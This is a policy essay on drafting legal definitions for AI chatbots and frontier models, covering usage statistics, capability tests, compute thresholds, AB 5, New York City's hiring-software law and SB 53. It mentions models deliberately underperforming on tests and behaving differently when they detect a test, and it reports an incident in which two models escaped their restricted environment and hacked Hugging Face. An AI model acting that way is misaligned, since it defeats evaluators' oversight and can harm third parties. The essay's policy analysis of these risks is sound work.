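### Share of messages and share of people

A law could instead depend on how people use a chatbot, but the evidence on this seems contradictory. Company records suggest that companionship is a small part of what people do with general-purpose assistants, while surveys suggest that a large share of young people use them for companionship.

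OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study of the company's own records, carried out with economists. The study found that three-quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent were games or role-play. In 2025, Anthropic similarly reported that about 2.9 percent of Claude conversations were emotional or personal, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent.

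In a 2025 survey, McStay and his colleague Vian Bakir screened 1,279 British teenagers and found that about 79 percent had used an AI companion. They then questioned 1,009 users aged 13 to 18, and 78 percent named ChatGPT. The most common reason for use was getting advice, while romance and sex came last at around 5 percent. Just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI, and 7 percent were withdrawing into these relationships.

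Other surveys also find widespread use. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported by 404 Media in November 2026, a third had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. In a survey of British adults by Kirk and colleagues, 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily. Of those who had used AI for these purposes, 68 percent used general-purpose assistants and 5 percent used apps made for companionship.

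Both kinds of evidence can be right. Imagine an assistant with 1,000 users who each send 100 messages a week.

| Who sends the personal messages | Personal messages a week | Share of all messages | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 users send 10 each | 2,000 | 2% | 20% |
| 20 users send 100 each and write about nothing else | 2,000 | 2% | 2% |

The company's records would show 2 percent in both cases. A survey asking people whether they had ever confided in the assistant would find that 20 percent had in the first case and 2 percent in the second, although the second group is probably in more danger.

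The categories also differ. A company might count a teenager's question about how to make up with a friend as practical guidance, while the teenager might tell a survey that she uses ChatGPT as a companion. The British survey's "companion" category included people who mainly wanted advice, which helps explain why its figure is so much higher than Gallup's 33 percent.

Only 1.9 percent of messages are about relationships and personal reflection, but at 2.5 billion messages a day that is about 47 million.

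The share of messages that are personal is a poor measure for a legal definition because a company can lower it without changing anything for the people at risk. If the study helper's maker added a popular spelling game, the share would fall while the girl went on confiding in the chatbot every night. A better measure is how many people regularly have personal conversations with the product. The illustrative test for companion systems set the threshold at one regular user in a hundred, and a law could add a fixed number, such as 10,000 minors, to cover a huge assistant whose lonely users are a tiny minority. That test counts only people who have such conversations in most weeks, so it would exclude someone who mentioned a bad day once, while a survey asking whether people had "ever" done so would include them.

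A regulator can check a popular product by survey without the company's help. Four in five of the British teenagers had used an AI companion, so 1,009 users were easy to find. For an app used by one teenager in 200, a regulator would have to contact about 200,000 teenagers to find 1,000 users, so it would need the company's records instead.

### Testing what a frontier model can do

For frontier models, evaluators test whether a model has a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems. They give it tasks that require the skill, along with suitable tools, and count its successes. They may compare its score with those of human experts, or with those of beginners working with and without the model's help. Nobody can safely test whether a model's advice would produce a working biological weapon, so evaluators use written questions or harmless laboratory tasks instead.

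A test's result depends heavily on how hard the evaluator tries. If a model solves a hacking task in one attempt out of five, it will probably fail a single attempt, but it has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8^10). A patient attacker with a modest budget could make ten attempts, so a test that allowed only one would understate the danger.

Failures are also weaker evidence than successes. If a model fails 30 independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Evaluators would need about 300 straight failures to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and that result would apply only to the prompts and tools they used.

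The format of a test also affects its results. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite an experiment in which 15 leading models did about 39 percent worse when they received the same instructions over several messages instead of all at once. They also cite a review of 445 AI benchmarks, which found that only 16 percent included any statistical testing.

The developer usually controls most of these choices. It decides how much computing power the model may use on each task, who writes the prompts, which tools the model gets, and whether outside evaluators can test a version without safeguards. It can stop looking for better prompts while the score is still low, and it largely decides which results to publish. A developer could deliberately make a model underperform in a test, or the model could deliberately underperform without the developer's knowledge. Recent models also often treat a prompt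 as a possible test, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

A capability test is more reliable for deciding that a law covers a model than for deciding that it doesn't. If an evaluator gets a model to break into a well-protected system, the developer can hardly argue that it lacks the skill, but if the evaluator fails, the model may still have it.

### A trigger tied to the best score

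A drafter could cover every model that scores close to the best one instead of setting a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Suppose a law covers any model scoring within 14 points of the best, which is roughly a year behind if the best score rises about 14 points a year. Fable 5.2's release would have raised the cut-off from 155 to 160 overnight, and a model scoring 157 would no longer have been covered because another company had released a better one. The EU Act's comparison with the most advanced models has the same weakness. A law could prevent this by keeping a model covered for a set period, such as three years from its release.

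An important advantage of the trigger is that developers want high scores. They use benchmark results to sell their models, so deliberately scoring low on a public index would lose them customers. In this respect the trigger resembles the public-trading line in American business tax. Independent researchers can also test any model on public sale, whatever its developer reports.

The index can't score a model before training ends, or one that a company keeps for internal use without giving access. An index trigger would therefore have to work alongside a compute threshold.

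A model's general ability is also an imperfect predictor of its particular skills. Epoch AI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index. On tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which its staff graded by hand, the two were 17 points apart. Two models with the same index score could differ at least as much in their ability to help with a cyberattack.

### Which criteria are hardest to fake

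The table ranks the criteria from hardest to easiest to fake, based on a rough judgement. The cost is what a regulator or outside evaluator would pay to check the company's answer.

| Criterion | How a company could fake or avoid it | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a public index | Release a weaker model, and lose customers | Low for models on public sale |
| Training compute | Report too little, or use methods that the law doesn't count | Low with a cloud provider's records, high if the company owns its chips |
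| Number of people who regularly confide in a chatbot | Classify personal conversations as something else | High, because it requires private records or a large survey |
| Behaviour of the finished product in undercover tests | Recognise the testers, or switch off the tested behaviour | Low to moderate |
| Tests for dangerous skills | Use weak prompts, few attempts or poor tools | High, because it requires specialists and access to the model without safeguards |
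| Benchmark score of the underlying model | Add different instructions to the finished product | Very low |
| The maker's description of its product | Rewrite it | Almost nothing |

Undercover tests rank below usage figures because a company can change its chatbot's behaviour in an afternoon but can't easily stop lonely people from confiding in it. However, the tests cost far less and don't require reading users' private messages, so it makes sense to use them first. A regulator could test the hundred most popular chatbots every year, apply the law to the clearly affectionate ones, and demand usage records only from companies with borderline results.

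The high cost of testing for dangerous skills is easier to justify because only a handful of developers train the most capable models. Regulators could use the index and compute figures to decide which models to test, then pay specialists to test those with as many attempts and as much computing power as a determined attacker would use.

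## What it costs to cover too much

When tests can't settle whether a law should cover a system, a drafter who worries about evasion will tend to cover it. People who favour narrow definitions think this does more harm than drafters admit. If a chatbot outside the law hurts a child, it makes the news, but nobody reports on the pupils who lost a useful tutor because its maker shut out everyone under 18. Broad laws can also do the most harm to small companies that were never part of the problem. These companies have to comply or close, while a large company that wants to escape the law can pay for lawyers and lobbyists.

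California's AB 5 is the best test of this argument because economists have tried to measure how it affected people who hadn't been misclassified.

### Jobs after AB 5

The *New York Times* reported that Vox Media cut 200 part-time freelance jobs and cited AB 5 as the reason. To find out whether such cuts amounted to a wider loss of work, *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification* (Palagashvili, Suarez and colleagues, 2024) compared California with 15 states and the District of Columbia, all of which kept a looser test similar to *Borello*. The study was published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University.

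Palagashvili and colleagues used data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, for January 2011 to September 2023. They left out the occupations that legislators had exempted and measured how the gap in self-employment between California and the other states changed after September 2019, when AB 5 passed. If self-employment had grown by 2 percent elsewhere and fallen by 8 percent in California, for example, they would estimate that the law reduced it by about 10 percent. They also sorted occupations into four groups by how common self-employment had been in 2018.

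| Occupations | Self-employed | Employees | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those studied | −10.5% | No clear change | −4.4% |
| Least self-employment | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Second group | −6.7% | −11.5% | −10.6% |
| Third group | −27.9% | −5.6% | −7.3% |
| Most self-employment | −17.7% | +10.2% | No clear change |

In the occupations with the most self-employment, where AB 5's ABC test should matter most, the number of employees rose by about 10 percent and total employment hardly changed, which is roughly what the legislature wanted. Opponents of the law usually quote the overall figures instead. Employee jobs fell most in the second group, where relatively few people were self-employed. A law about contractors seems unlikely to have removed more than a tenth of the payroll jobs there, so something else about California probably contributed.

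The pandemic is the obvious alternative explanation for the drop in employment, since it reached California within weeks of AB 5 taking effect. Palagashvili and colleagues repeated the analysis without the data from March 2020 to March 2022 and still found falls of 14.5 percent in self-employment and 3.5 percent in total employment. Excluding those years helps their case, but it doesn't remove the pandemic's lasting effects. A restaurant that closed in 2020 and never reopened would still be missing from the 2023 figures.

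Leaving out the exempt occupations caused a different problem. The survey's job categories are broad, so removing newspaper carriers also removed truck drivers, and removing construction subcontractors also removed construction labourers. Misclassification is common in both trades, so the main estimates omit many of the workers AB 5 was most likely to help. Palagashvili and colleagues report that putting the exempt occupations back doesn't change the results much. A separate estimate for those occupations would have been a useful check, because a similar fall there would suggest a cause other than the law.

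They also acknowledge that the survey isn't designed for estimates this detailed and records only a person's main job. Their method requires employment in California and the other states to have followed the same trend before AB 5, and they note that it didn't always. They therefore describe their finding as an association and advise caution about cause. Reason's headline, *California's Attack on Gig Work Predictably Drove Workers Out of Jobs*, left out that caution.

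In a later Mercatus publication, *The Impact of ABC Tests on Labor Markets*, Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025) made the stronger claim that ABC tests cause employment to fall. They summarised a study of nine states with the tests, which they hadn't yet published in full. In those states, self-employment fell by 6.43 percent, employee jobs by 4.73 percent and total employment by 4.79 percent. Self-employed people made up about 9 percent of workers in the California study's data. If the nine states are similar, the loss of self-employment explains less than one percentage point of the fall in total employment. Nearly all the rest must come from employees, whose status the ABC test doesn't change. They call the fall in employee jobs "surprising", and it is also a reason to doubt the estimate.

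*The Labor Market Effects of Codifying the New Jersey ABC Test* (2025), a comment on proposed state regulations, argues against broad tests. It claims that ABC tests have an "overkill effect" because they end legitimate contracts without producing payroll jobs to replace them. Audits based on random samples find that 1 to 4 percent of workers are misclassified, and the comment argues from this that at least 95 percent of contractor relationships are legitimate.

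That conclusion doesn't follow, because the audit figure is a share of all workers, not of contractors. According to the 2024 Mercatus study, between 10 and 29 percent of American workers contract as their main source of income. If the true figure is 10 percent, between 10 and 40 percent of contractors are misclassified. If it is 29 percent, roughly 3 to 14 percent are. In either case, most contractors would be correctly classified, and a test that presumes otherwise puts some of their work at risk.

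*When Gig Workers No Longer Gig*, a study by Lin and co-researchers, reached a different result. It compared freelancers in California with those in other states on Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers. After AB 5, the Californians' monthly earnings rose by about 8 percent while their hourly pay fell by 1.6 percent, according to the University of Florida's *Gig worker protection law boosted overall earnings but dropped hourly pay*. Their hours must therefore have risen by nearly 10 percent. The researchers think that employers cut hourly pay to cover the cost of benefits and that freelancers worked longer to qualify for them.

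Palagashvili and colleagues object to Upwork data because the client may be in another state and AB 5 may not apply to the job. Lin's study also measures the earnings of people working through one platform, while the Mercatus study measures how many people have work at all, so both could be right.

In *The vast majority of California's independent contractors are still covered*, a study for the University of California, Berkeley's labour centre, Jacobs, Lopezlira and Vázquez (2023) estimated that, after AB 5's exemptions, the ABC test still applied to 67 percent of people who contract as their main job, and to another 25 percent unless they met strict conditions. The exempt 8 percent were mostly in well-paid occupations such as law and medicine. The exemptions therefore protected high earners from the costs of a broad test more fully than janitors or childcare workers, although janitors and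 childcare workers also had more to gain from the test.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the ABC test, says the test has reduced misclassification in the states that use it. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, forecast in *New Study Finds Millions Could Lose Work if U.S. Reclassifies Contractors* (2022) that a national rule could cost 3.4 million workers income. New Jersey's proposed regulations drew more than 9,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Adopts Final Independent Contractor Regulations* (2026). The state adopted them in May 2026 anyway, after removing some examples that businesses had objected to.

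The finding that self-employment fell in California is credible, because the drop appears in every group where self-employment was common and AB 5 was meant to cause it. Some self-employed people became employees, and some probably lost work they wanted. The evidence that AB 5 reduced total employment is much weaker.

### Models caught by a fixed threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year even if nobody amends the law. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many. They wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and worked in three steps:

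1. They projected the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year.
2. They assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that.
3. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

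| Date | Models above 10^25 operations | Models above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, estimated count | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2026, forecast | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| End of 2027, forecast | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| End of 2028, forecast | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals. Many developers don't publish their compute, so any count for 2026 is also an estimate. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027, which is close to the forecast.

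Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023 and found that the real counts fell inside its ranges. This is a weak check, because they built the method with data from those same years. Their database also leaves out less prominent models, so the real numbers could be higher. But the forecast includes models that companies release only in China and others that European or American rules may not reach. It also counts models rather than companies, and one company may account for a dozen.

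How much this matters depends on what compliance costs the developer of each covered model. Suppose the European duties, which include evaluations and cybersecurity, cost $700,000 per model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that adds 1 percent to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations and 10 percent to a run of 10^25. If computing becomes four times cheaper, the smaller run costs $1.75 million and the same duties add 40 percent. The developer might well cancel the release or train a smaller model. By then its model would be far behind the frontier, since Kumar and Manning expect about 27 models above 10^27 operations by the end of 2028.

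They suggest instead setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Every three months, for example, a regulator could look up the largest existing model and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Once somebody trained a model with 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. Under this rule, they forecast a median of 14 to 16 newly covered models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35.

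A relative threshold, like the EU Act's comparison with the most advanced models, keeps the number of covered models steady, which is convenient for a regulator with a fixed staff, but it can leave out a model that is still dangerous. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between a relative and an absolute threshold depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being near the frontier. Oddly, under a relative threshold, the company with the largest training run could also release its competitors from their duties with its next model.

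The case for narrow definitions is weaker for frontier models than for freelancers. Even the high forecast for 2028 is about 300 models, made by companies that can spend millions of dollars on each. The case gets stronger if legislators leave a threshold unchanged for a decade.

### When the law covers every chatbot

Broad chatbot laws affect far more companies than narrow ones do, along with nearly everyone who uses a chatbot. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published in August 2026 by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. ITIF objects that most of them don't distinguish companions from general-purpose assistants. The CHAT Act, a federal bill that would have required a parent to register a child's account with an AI companion, defined companions broadly enough to include ChatGPT and, ITIF argues, even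 Apple's Siri.

If a definition covers too much, most adults would notice the age checks. A company can't treat minors differently until it knows which users are minors, so it has to check everyone. Users can easily lie about their birth date. Requiring an identity document ends anonymity and excludes adults without one. Software can instead estimate age, as ChatGPT does from account details and the times of day a person is active. Adults it misclassifies as minors must take a selfie to get the normal version back.

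ITIF cites a success rate of 99.3 percent for one age-estimation service with 13- to 17-year-olds, but that figure doesn't show how often such a service mistakes adults for minors. If an assistant had 50 million adult users and its software mistook 2 percent of them for minors, a million adults would have to submit a face scan or accept a restricted product.

ITIF would rather have parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, so that apps could read the mark without collecting anything else. This protects adults' privacy well, but it does nothing for a child whose parents never set the mark or who uses a parent's old phone.

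A broad ban could also take away help. ITIF cites research finding that one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental-health advice, and reports that a shortage of mental-health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans. Some teenagers ask a chatbot about sexuality or abuse because they can't safely ask at home. A company facing penalties under a vague definition may make its chatbot refuse to discuss these subjects with any user.

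The main reply comes from families who have sued AI companies. Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, had confided in ChatGPT. Sewell Seltzer III, who died at 14, had confided in a chatbot on Character.AI. A law limited to products sold as companions would have covered Character.AI's chatbot but not ChatGPT. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* cites a finding by Common Sense Media, a children's safety organisation, that 70 percent of teenagers used generative AI. A narrow definition would therefore leave out the chatbots that most teenagers use.

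A law can cover an assistant without closing it to children. After Raine's death, OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive, and announced in October 2025 that it could relax the restrictions in most cases. Character.AI first built a more cautious model for minors, then ended their open-ended conversations. Public Knowledge, a technology policy and free expression advocacy group, prefers a safer version for minors to a ban. Even ITIF supports laws that make chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services. The two sides disagree much less about who should owe light duties than about who should owe heavy ones.

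The original GUARD Act would have banned under-18s only from AI companions. Its age-check requirement covered a broader group, any chatbot that "produces expressive content or responses not fully predetermined by the developer". Public Knowledge overstated the bill's reach when it cited this broader definition to argue that under-18s would be kept away from almost every chatbot. However, EFF had reason to think that even the definition of AI companions could include ChatGPT.

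Repeated notices are a smaller problem, but they could undermine the rest of a law. ITIF expects people to click through them without reading, as they do with cookie banners. It is probably right, at least about a notice that appears every three hours on a chatbot that everybody knows is a machine. A notice that appears everywhere also has less effect on a user who has started to forget that the chatbot is a machine.

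ITIF's objection to rules on flattery is less convincing. ITIF notes that one user might see "please" as sycophancy and another as politeness, which is a fair complaint about the definition. But it also cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer flattering models even when they give bad advice, and it treats this preference as a reason not to regulate flattery. In a law that protects children, the same preference could equally be a reason to regulate it.

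Courts may also strike down a law whose definition is too broad. ITIF expects First Amendment challenges to bans, time limits and rules on harmful content, though it cites no ruling on a chatbot law. The nearest precedent that Public Knowledge discusses is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. Public Knowledge thinks a similar rule for erotic chatbots would probably survive, but it opposes age limits on chatbots in general. If a state uses one definition to cover erotic chatbots and all others, a court might block the rule for all of them.

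Small developers object that broad liability would hurt them more than large companies. Public Knowledge discusses the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would make developers liable for harm caused by defective AI systems. A company worth $500 billion can treat an occasional lawsuit as a nuisance, but a few engineers who publish an open model can't control who builds a chatbot on it, and might stop publishing rather than risk being sued. Broad liability could therefore leave the largest companies with fewer competitors.

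### Duties that grow in steps

Investors care how an all-or-nothing definition is applied. De Cesari, Dutordoir and colleagues (2024) found that gig companies' share prices fell on average when governments announced plans to reclassify workers as employees. If duties instead increased in steps, a company would gain less by avoiding any one step, and a mistaken classification would do less harm.

Under a law like New York's 2025 one, the study helper's maker could escape every duty by removing the product's unprompted emotional questions, and would gain $3.7 million a year by doing so. A law could instead attach part of the same $4 million cost to each behaviour.

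| What the chatbot does | Yearly cost of the duties | What the behaviour earns |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to the public | $100,000 | The whole business |
| Discusses users' personal lives | $1.4 million | $2 million |
| Remembers personal matters | $2 million | $5 million |
| Asks unprompted emotional questions | $500,000 | $300,000 |

Dropping the questions now saves the maker $500,000 and loses it $300,000, so it gains only $200,000 and still owes the other $3.5 million. Dropping memory or personal conversation would cost more than it saved. The only change worth making is to drop the questions, so that the product no longer messages a worried girl at ten at night, and the legislature presumably wanted that change.

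Applying the law in steps also makes errors cheaper. Suppose a regulator wrongly decides that a spelling tutor asks emotional questions because it sends "Nervous about tomorrow's test?" The mistake would cost the tutor's maker $4 million if that one behaviour triggered the whole law, but $500,000 with steps.

The critics' argument still applies to the bottom step. If compliance cost $100,000 a year for each of 2,000 harmless customer-service bots, the law would cost $200 million a year and protect hardly anyone. That step should require very little, perhaps a notice and a helpline number.

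Steps also create more lines to dispute, as carmakers showed with the gas guzzler tax and Uber showed when it fought to keep its drivers out of Britain's middle category, "worker". Small steps weaken the incentive to dispute them, but three steps don't help much if one of them adds most of the cost.

Frontier laws already work partly this way, since California places heavier duties on large developers than on small ones. Kumar and Manning also recommend lighter duties for less risky models. If the EU required only notification and basic tests above 10^25 operations and reserved the expensive duties for models above 10^26, about half of the 165 models Kumar and Manning expect by the end of 2028 would face only the lighter duties. The Commission would still need a way to move a smaller model up if its test results were alarming.

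A ban on minors is the hardest duty to apply in part, because a company either admits a fifteen-year-old or doesn't. Drafters can avoid this problem by restricting features instead of products, as California's Adam's Law does with its default settings. If that law wrongly covers a homework app, students can still use the app for tutoring, though less conveniently.

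## Who applies the definition and keeps it current

At first, a company usually decides for itself whether a law covers it. For example, no regulator sees a study helper before launch, so its maker can read the definition, conclude that the product is a tutor the law doesn't cover, and release it. Often nobody reviews that conclusion. New York City's law on hiring software shows how little outsiders can learn when companies classify themselves.

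### Hiring software in New York City

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year to compare the tool's results across sexes, races and ethnic groups. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The law covers only software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, an employer does this if it:

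- relies on the software's score or ranking alone
- gives the score more weight than any other criterion
- uses the score to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

Suppose two employers rent the same program. The law covers the first, which counts the program's score for 40 percent of the decision and the interview and CV for 30 percent each. It doesn't cover the second, which counts the score for 30 percent and the interview for 40 percent. An applicant can't see the difference. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, employers can properly say they are not covered as long as human managers play the predominant role. An employer that says this may be careful, or it may have added the kind of superficial human involvement that Yew and colleagues predicted for the EU AI Act.

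For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City had posted 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided its software falls outside the definition, or may have sent its notices by email. It may also have paid for an audit and hidden the result. The study calls this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell lawful silence from unlawful silence. If only 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 reports would mean nearly all of them complied. If 200 did, more than nine in ten failed to publish.

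The researchers also asked the employers directly. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

The published audits looked suspiciously good. As a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a group's selection rate shouldn't fall below 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below that line. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum score, so a bad result doesn't violate it. Publishing one,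 however, gives evidence to anyone suing under federal discrimination law, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines.

The city did little to check compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

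The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), it now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and its commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. More staff should catch more errors in published audits. But to find employers that have wrongly classified themselves, the department would have to ask how they use their software. It has promised to conduct interviews and watch demonstrations of tools "where appropriate".

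*Null Compliance* recommends removing most of the employer's discretion. The law could cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. The study describes this as tying the law to the system's purpose, but the test depends on what the software produces. An employer therefore couldn't avoid the law by rewriting a policy. The test would also cover some trivial tools, such as a program that sorts applicants by years of experience.

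### When a credit score is the decision

The EU's highest court faced a similar question about credit scores and looked at what happened to the applicants. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. Exceptions come with duties, including giving the person meaningful information about the logic involved.

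A German woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender a negative report. SCHUFA told her her score but kept secret how it weighted the factors. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the view that SCHUFA only calculated credit scores and the bank alone made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice therefore ruled that producing the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be "a risk of circumventing" the law, because SCHUFA would escape the duties that apply to decision-makers and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

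A city that applied this reasoning to hiring would compare the software's scores with the employer's decisions. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the employer interviews 100. If 96 of those came from the software's top 100, the score in effect decided who got an interview, whatever weight the employer's policy gives it. This test requires the employer's records, which is one reason to put the burden of proof on the employer.

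In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Genicot points out a weakness in the ruling. The same score could count as a decision when one bank relies on it alone but not when another treats it as one factor among several, yet the agency has to know its duties before it sells the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision and notes that American law already makes credit agencies disclose scores regardless of how anyone uses them.

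### AI developers classifying their own models

By 2025 the leading American developers had promised governments to publish safety reports on important new models, but each company decided which models counted. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, the safety report it usually publishes with a major model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". When OpenAI added it to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems explained that the model offered no new ways of interacting and was no more intelligent than o3, an existing OpenAI model. OpenAI also published some of its safety test results on a new web page.

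The explanation was a reasonable account of the added risk, but it would be a weak legal definition because a company could exempt a powerful model by pointing to a stronger one of its own. Outsiders also couldn't check GPT-4.1 against a compute threshold, since OpenAI hadn't published the model's compute figure.

Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent document. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a 2024 international commitment, and it replied that it was keeping its public commitments. No regulator ruled on either company's release, because no law in force at the time required the reports.

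California's SB 53 now requires a transparency report when a developer gives others access to a new frontier model. A company might try to use the law's exception for outside testing by calling the users of an "experimental" chatbot testers. That argument would be weak for a product like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google offered to paying subscribers from the start.

SB 53 leaves other definitions to the companies. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, so the framework's wording determines when many safeguards apply. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken this rule with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put the model in that category, but the Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have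 added the safeguards.

OpenAI denied breaking the law, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in this model. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the framework's wording was clear.

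According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the high threshold for cybersecurity but applied that category anyway. OpenAI was also unsure how to measure the model's autonomy, but in that case it chose the category with fewer safeguards. A company that writes the definition, runs the tests and interprets the results can make such choices without anyone else's approval.

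The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

By then a more serious event had exposed another gap in SB 53. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not apply, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. The law's definition of a reportable incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said it was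 a mistake that the law didn't cover the hack, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The attorney general used other powers. His office opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation* (2026). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). In the lawsuit, he calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim that doesn't depend on whether a model counts as frontier or an incident counts as critical.

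### Changing a definition after the law passes

Even a company that classifies itself honestly may be applying an outdated definition. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. In California, a state department reviews SB 53's definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which has to pass a new law to change them.

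The difference matters if training methods keep improving as fast as they have. At the rate assumed earlier, with efficiency doubling every nine months, developers would need about a sixth as much compute after two years. If California took two years to act on a recommendation, a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 operations could by then match a model that had needed 10^26 operations. The European Commission can act faster, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to changing its figure.

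A regulator may need the power to change what a definition measures as well as its numerical threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes American export controls from the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An AI regulator that could adjust only a training-compute threshold would have the same trouble if most of a model's ability came from the computing it does while answering.

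Maldonado suggests that the US Congress should have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with industry. However, American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, a process that often takes months or years. White House review can add several more months for the most economically significant rules. Congress can set a deadline or shorten the procedure.

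### What *Loper Bright* changed

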